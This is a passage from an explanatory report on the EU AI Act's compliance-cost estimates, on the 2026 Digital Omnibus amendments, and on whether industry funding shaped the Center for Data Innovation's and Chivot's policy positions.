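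In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (August 2021), Meeri Haataja and Joanna Bryson examine both the Commission's figures and the Center's. They point out that the Commission's impact assessment and the CEPS study behind it are separate documents, and that the Commission deliberately left out some costs that CEPS had counted. They write that the Center apparently missed this. CEPS makes the same complaint and adds that the page numbers Mueller cites do not exist in the impact assessment.

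The confusion matters most for quality management systems. Commission staff left out their cost because most AI companies already have one, and told the press that including it would be "misleading". Mueller included it and attributed the result to the Commission. The Commission's choice is reasonable for a mature manufacturer, but it omits the largest single expense for a new firm.

The €31 billion figure remained in use after the dispute. It appears in the headline of a March 2026 article, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, by Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads DigitalEurope, the trade association where Chivot worked before she joined the Center. The article does not explain the figure or cite the Center (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026). It gives DigitalEurope's own estimate of €3.3 billion a year, which would take more than nine years to add up to €31 billion. It also says that compliance costs could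 cut AI investment by 20 percent. The €31 billion and 20 percent figures both match Mueller's, so the Center is probably the source, but nothing in the article confirms it.

If so, the headline revived a forecast for a period that had already passed. Mueller's five years ended in 2025, before the duties whose costs he estimated had begun to apply. Companies may have spent money preparing for them, but the costs he predicted did not arrive when he expected.

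### The Act becomes law, then Brussels softens it

Chivot's side at first lost on the AI Act. The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and entered into force that August. It kept the conformity checks for high-risk systems that she had opposed in 2020. During the negotiations, Parliament and the member states also added a chapter the Commission had not proposed, covering general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots.

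The political mood changed within months. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, reads Draghi's 2024 competitiveness report as blaming the EU's economic troubles largely on inconsistent and restrictive regulation. Draghi also reported that Europe attracted $8 billion of venture capital for AI in 2023, compared with $68 billion in the United States. In November 2024, EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution". On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to amend the AI Act, the GDPR and other digital laws. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, reports that its backers promised savings of €5 billion by 2029.

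The AI part is now law. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The member states, meeting as the Council, adopted it on 29 June, the date on the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), and it took effect in July. The main changes, as the Council described them in *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement carried by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, are:

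- Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028.
- The AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission can add AI requirements through the machinery rules instead.
- Where other product laws already contain similar AI requirements, the Commission can limit the AI Act's application.
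- The Commission must publish guidance that helps makers of regulated products comply at the lowest burden.
- A new ban covers AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

The delay occurred because the official technical standards were not ready. Companies that follow these standards can presume that they comply with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management systems, came out only in October 2026. It covers the item that made up most of Mueller's €400,000, so firms can now start to find out what that duty costs in practice.

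The machinery exemption addresses the complaint that some firms drop projects rather than comply. Mueller's calculations could not include these cases, because the firms never pay compliance costs. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer whose safety barriers kept shutting down production at night because animals set them off. The company developed an AI camera to tell animals from people, but gave up after looking at the Act's requirements. This is one anecdote from a lobby group, and it is impossible to say how common such cases are.

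### Chivot's demands and the Omnibus

The GDPR part of the Omnibus is not law. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The two then have to reach a deal. The table compares Chivot's demands with both parts of the package as of early December 2026. The first five rows are the reforms she and Castro proposed in 2019, and the last three come from her White Paper response.

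| What Chivot wanted | What the Omnibus offered | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| An EU body to authorise data use in the public interest | Nothing similar among the main changes | No change |
| Reuse of data at minimal risk | AI training on the ground of legitimate interests; a wider definition of scientific research | Council backs the training rule; its first draft dropped the research definition |
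| No broad right to human review | More room for fully automated decisions | The Council's first draft dropped this |
| Basic explanations only | Nothing similar among the main changes | No change |
| Fines in proportion to harm | Nothing similar among the main changes | No change |
| No onerous conformity tests | Later dates for high-risk duties | Law; the tests remain |
| Legal certainty and lower costs | Delay and simpler compliance | Law, with fixed dates and promised guidance |
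| The innovation principle instead of precaution | No change of principle | The Act keeps its risk-based structure |

The rule on AI training is the closest match to what Chivot and Castro proposed, though not a very close one. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Council's text would let companies use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent. Many developers already rely on that ground, but lawyers dispute whether they may. The new article would write into law roughly what Sartor and Lagioia thought the GDPR already allowed. Chivot and Castro had instead asked for an exception to purpose limitation for data that stay within one organisation. A legal ground for training does not by itself settle whether a company may reuse data it collected for another purpose.

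The Commission moved towards Chivot's position on automated decisions, but the member states then moved away from it. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed a Council draft from early 2026 in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The draft dropped the Commission's changes to Article 22 and to the definitions of research and personal data. White confirms in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states' October position keeps the existing definition of personal data. Chivot and Castro had not asked to change that definition in their five reforms, so the Commission went further than they had.

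Her White Paper demands did better, because the AI part has passed, but the delay leaves the structure she opposed in place. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the AI Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says the EU has only gained time.

None of this shows that Chivot influenced the Omnibus. EU leaders cited Draghi's report and an earlier one by Enrico Letta, and the legislators gave missing standards as a reason for the delay, which was not her argument. Csernatoni also points to pressure from Washington, where Vice President JD Vance was urging Europe to ease its technology rules. Chivot later advised the European People's Party. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the AI part through Parliament, belongs to that party, but this does not show that Chivot worked on the file.

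### Objections to the new course

Civil-society groups object mainly to the GDPR part. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that trade unions, consumer organisations and rights groups attacked the Commission's plans as the biggest setback for digital fundamental rights. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that campaigners call the training rule a "blanket permission". The phrase is too strong for the Council's version, which Rudl says keeps people's right to object. But that right is of limited use to people who do not know that a company is training on their data, and removing data from a finished model is hard.

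Campaigners are not the only critics. The EU's data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the Commission's new definition "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Lokke Moerel, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, thinks the Commission's original proposals on AI training would create more problems than they solve. If she is right, the reform could add to the legal uncertainty that Chivot complained about.

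In March 2026, before the final text existed, the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel disputed the economic premise in *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets*. It argued that there is "no convincing evidence" that protecting fundamental rights explains the weakness of European AI. Europe's share of world spending on high-tech research fell from 22 percent in 2003, when the US share was 55 percent, to 18 percent ten years later, before the GDPR applied. Private investment in AI from 2013 to 2024 was $471 billion in the United States, $119 billion in China and around $50 billion in the EU. Bruegel puts more weight on access to finance and on energy costs. European industry paid more than twice as much for electricity in 2024 as Chinese industry did.

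These figures, like Bradford's argument, are good evidence that Europe's lag has older and larger causes than its privacy law, but they do not show that the law has no effect.

Bruegel's other example, China, is weaker. Bruegel points out that China's best models are close behind America's although Chinese companies face strict and changing rules. Many of those rules govern the content of chatbot responses, whereas Chivot and Castro were concerned with access to personal data, which they thought Chinese companies had in abundance. Bruegel also concedes that China's shifting decrees discourage investment by creating uncertainty, which is close to Chivot's argument about vague rules.

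Some of Bruegel's criticisms concern the proposal, not the law. It objected that developers who judge their own system not to be high-risk would no longer have to register it, but the adopted text still requires registration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Its warning about machines dismissing workers without human involvement depends on the changes to Article 22, which the Council's first draft left out. Bruegel also fears that weaker protection could reduce trust, and therefore demand for digital services, but it doesn't estimate the loss and expects demand for AI to grow whatever regulators do.

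## The charge that industry funding shapes the Center's positions

Some critics have questioned the Center's funding as well as its positions. The Center is part of ITIF, which funds its work and takes money from several of the companies that EU data and AI rules affect most. ITIF does not dispute this, but it denies that the money determines what its analysts conclude.

### What ITIF discloses

ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. The current list has 61 entries, among them Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Google's parent company Alphabet and the AI developer Anthropic. Twelve entries are drug and health companies or their trade association, and Boeing, Walmart and a railway company also appear. Five entries are foundations, and one is "Anonymous".

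The list gives no amounts, so a company that gave $11,000 looks the same as one that gave $1 million. Nobody outside ITIF can use it to work out what share of the budget comes from technology companies. It also does not show how much of the money reaches the Center.

Other sources give a few amounts. The Hewlett Foundation's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* records a grant of $100,000 over two years, awarded in November 2020. *Information Technology Industry Council*, an entry in LittleSis, a database of ties between powerful people and organisations, shows that the council, a technology trade association, gave ITIF $199,015 between 2011 and 2014. Neither figure includes what Google or Microsoft gave while Chivot worked at the Center.

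The Center for Data Innovation discloses less than ITIF. Its *About the Center* mentions "a diverse range of corporations, charitable foundations, and individual contributors" but names none of them.

ITIF's board also had close ties to industry, at least in 2021. That July, The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) listed eight members, from Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, Google, Oracle, Qualcomm, the chipmaker TSMC and the telephone company Sprint. Seven worked in government affairs or public policy, and the eighth had done so until 2020. The article did not list the whole board, and its membership may have changed since.

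### The dispute over the EU register

The EU Transparency Register is a public database of organisations that try to influence EU policy. In September 2020, while Chivot was still at the Center, two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany, compared entries in it. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech Lobbying* (2020), Google's entry mentioned its membership of the Center, but the Center's entry did not mention Google. The two groups considered this a clear violation of the register's code of conduct, which requires lobbyists to name any clients or members they represent. Corporate Europe Observatory filed complaints against the Center and ITIF. It alleged that technology companies and their lobby groups seemed to have helped set up and fund the Center and oversee its work.

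Both groups also sit on the steering committee of ALTER-EU, an alliance that campaigns for stricter lobbying rules. That November, ALTER-EU complained in a letter to the EU commissioner Thierry Breton, *Privileged and unbalanced access by Big Tech lobby* (2020), that the Center refused to say which companies funded it. The alliance said this was why it was concerned that Margrethe Vestager, the Commission vice-president in charge of digital policy, planned to attend an AI policy conference. But it conceded that EU rules did not oblige think tanks to disclose their funding.

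This concession weakens the complaint but does not refute it. The Center arguably had to disclose its tie to Google if Google was a member, as Google's own entry stated, but not if Google was only a donor. It is unclear how the register's secretariat decided the complaints.

The campaign had some effect. In August 2021, the two groups reported in *The Lobby Network* (2021) that the Center had finally listed its funders after they publicly questioned its ties to large technology companies. But the list they cite is ITIF's, and they added that the Center's own website and policy papers still did not name the funders. If they are right, readers of Chivot's 2019 report could not have learned from the Center who was paying for it. This is a fair criticism whether or not the money influenced the report, because readers need to know about a possible conflict of interest before they can judge it.

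### Who made the charge

The Next Web made the charge most bluntly, a few days after Mueller published his €31 billion estimate. It advised readers to take the Center's warnings with "a Silicon Valley-sized grain of salt" because of who sat on ITIF's board. It also called the estimate "fuzzy, cherry-picked math" but did not identify a mistake in it, whereas CEPS checked the calculation in September and found one.

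Haataja and Bryson called the Center a "high-profile US lobbyist" in the abstract of their August 2021 paper. The word "lobbyist" is defensible, since the Center had an entry in the EU's lobbying register. Their objection to the estimate does not depend on the Center being a lobbyist.

*The Lobby Network* is the most relevant to Chivot because it names her. By the time it appeared, she was working for the European People's Party. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl call her move a "problematic revolving door case", because the party had the largest group in the European Parliament and one of its members was steering the Digital Markets Act, a law on the conduct of the largest online platforms. They also describe a November 2020 debate on that law, which the party's think tank, the Wilfried Martens Centre, organised and Google sponsored. Chivot spoke for the Center, alongside a speaker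 whose Google-sponsored study criticised the law, and nobody spoke for a consumer organisation.

These facts show that Chivot had access to an influential party and that Google paid for an event where she appeared. They do not show that Google chose her as a speaker or influenced what she said. They are also not relevant to her earlier argument about the GDPR and AI, which the two groups do not examine.

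SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, describes a wider network. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* argues that the largest technology companies fund think tanks, trade associations and consultancies that repeat one message: innovation brings growth, and regulation brings stagnation. Hearing it from so many organisations, policymakers get the impression of broad support. SOMO gives three examples from ITIF and the Center:

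- Mueller's €31 billion estimate;
- ITIF's claim in August 2022 that the Digital Markets Act favoured "precaution over innovation";
- the Center's defence of targeted advertising before Parliament voted on the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and their content.

None of these is Chivot's work, and the last two date from after she left. SOMO cites the €31 billion figure as an example of scaremongering without explaining what was wrong with the calculation.

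Other reports from the same campaigners concern lobbying in general and do not name the Center. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), written for Corporate Europe Observatory, describes how Google and Microsoft tried to keep general-purpose AI models out of the AI Act's stricter rules, so that the duties would fall on companies that adapt the models. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* counts 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, 84 of them with companies and trade associations. In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Digital Omnibus with the lobbying positions of technology companies and their associations, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU: 'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging* (2026). These reports are evidence that the industry lobbied hard and often got a hearing, but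 not evidence about the Center, still less about Chivot, who had left before most of this happened.

### ITIF's reply

SOMO asked ITIF for a response and published it. ITIF called the attempt to equate funding with a lack of independence and rigour "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense". It accused SOMO of evading the substance of its analysis and attacking the analysts instead. ITIF said SOMO was implying that it would have reached different conclusions without technology companies' money, and called this "false". It added that it had criticised major technology companies and supported reforms they did not want.

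SOMO answered that each organisation may well believe its own analysis, but that companies fund it because the analysis generally supports their positions. SOMO argued that it would be odd for companies to pay for research on laws that affect them without expecting any benefit. It also said that ITIF could not ignore the cumulative effect of everything the companies fund.

ITIF's claim to have criticised technology companies is hard to assess because the passages SOMO quotes contain no examples. ITIF has criticised a large platform at least once, though. When the social network X sued a group of advertisers that had stopped buying space on it, Castro called the lawsuit "fundamentally flawed" in a statement from ITIF (2024) and argued that companies are free to decide where they advertise. However, there is no evidence that X was funding ITIF at the time, and defending companies' freedom to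 spend their money as they like was consistent with ITIF's usual opposition to restrictions on business.

Chivot's own record contains better evidence of independence, although ITIF did not mention it. Google listed the Center among its memberships, but Chivot was more critical of the EU in public than Google was on two subjects. She was sceptical of the Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines, while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, welcomed them in a speech in Brussels, saying they had "a lot of commonality" with Google's own principles, as Schyns reports. She also wanted to overhaul the GDPR, which Pichai had praised.

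This counts against the idea that Chivot simply repeated what Google was saying, but it does not settle whether industry funding shapes the Center's positions. A company can praise a law in public and still be glad when somebody else attacks it, and Schyns regards voluntary ethics principles as themselves a lobbying tool.

### Dictation, selection and error

The critics' charge can mean three different things:

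- **Dictation:** funders tell the Center what to conclude, or its analysts adjust their conclusions to keep the money coming.
- **Selection:** companies give money to analysts who already agree with them, which helps those analysts reach a larger audience.
- **Error:** the Center's claims are false because industry pays for them.

The public evidence does not show that funders dictated the Center's positions. Donations and board seats gave companies a chance to influence the Center, but no critic has produced an instruction from a funder, a draft that a funder changed or a position that shifted after a donation. ITIF has a code of ethics that includes "independence from external direction or bias", according to the World Economic Forum's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation*, but a code shows only what an organisation says it intends. *The Lobby Network* suggests that the effects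 of funding can be subtle and emerge over time. That is plausible, since an analyst may avoid a subject without being asked to, but the report gives no example from the Center. The suggestion is also difficult to test because ITIF does not disclose how much each company gave, so outsiders cannot compare the amounts with what the Center wrote.

Think tanks with similar funders also reach different conclusions. CEPS, which criticized Mueller's estimate in detail, receives money from all the largest technology companies, according to Schyns. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, dates Google's support for CEPS to 2014. *The Lobby Network* names CERRE and Bruegel among the four policy groups with the most links to the ten biggest-spending digital companies. Yet it calls CERRE's study of the Digital Markets Act "rather balanced" and notes that Bruegel wanted stricter control of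 mergers. Bruegel later argued against deregulating AI. Technology money evidently does not force a think tank to oppose regulation, though the Center may depend on it more than these three.

There is stronger evidence for selection, some of it from ITIF. ITIF's *Big Tech Policy* describes a project dedicated to "identifying and opposing" laws, in the US and abroad, that weaken the competitive position of major American technology companies. A company that wants such laws opposed has an obvious reason to fund an organisation with that aim and no need to tell it what to write. The project belongs to ITIF, not the Center, and Chivot had no evident part in it. Still, its aim is compatible with her concern for Europe's competitiveness only as long as the same reform helps both American and European companies.

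SOMO's answer is that companies choose to fund analysts who already agree with them. ITIF says it would have reached the same conclusions without the money, but that does not rebut SOMO's claim, because analysts chosen for their existing views would be expected to do the same. The money can still matter, because it pays for staff, reports and events that might not otherwise exist. In The New York Times' *Big Tech Turns Its Lobbyists Loose on Europe, Alarming Regulators* (2020), Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, asked why companies spend so much in Brussels if think tanks are as independent as they insist. Companies may be paying to publicize opinions that the think tanks already hold.

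Still, SOMO infers the companies' motives from their general interests and has no document explaining why any of them supports ITIF. Some of ITIF's donors, such as the drug companies, probably care more about its work in other fields. Corporate funding of Bruegel and CERRE suggests that companies also pay for access or reputation, not only for agreement.

Industry funding does not prove that the Center's positions are wrong. If it did, CEPS's rebuttal of the Center would also be false, since CEPS takes technology money too. Mueller's headline figure would have been just as wrong if a charity had paid for it, and readers can judge the venture capital study that Chivot relied on without knowing who funds ITIF.

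Funding is still a good reason to check a claim, and most of Chivot and Castro's misreadings do make the GDPR look worse, as with the job-loss figures. This pattern is typical of advocacy, but sincere opponents of a law make the same kind of mistake without being paid to.

No critic has shown that funding altered Chivot's own work. Her career fits the idea that the Center hired someone who shared its views better than the idea that someone dictated her conclusions. She came to the Center from DigitalEurope, a trade association, and Wallace and Castro had made the core of the Center's case before her report. She may have formed her views while the trade association was paying her, or held them already.
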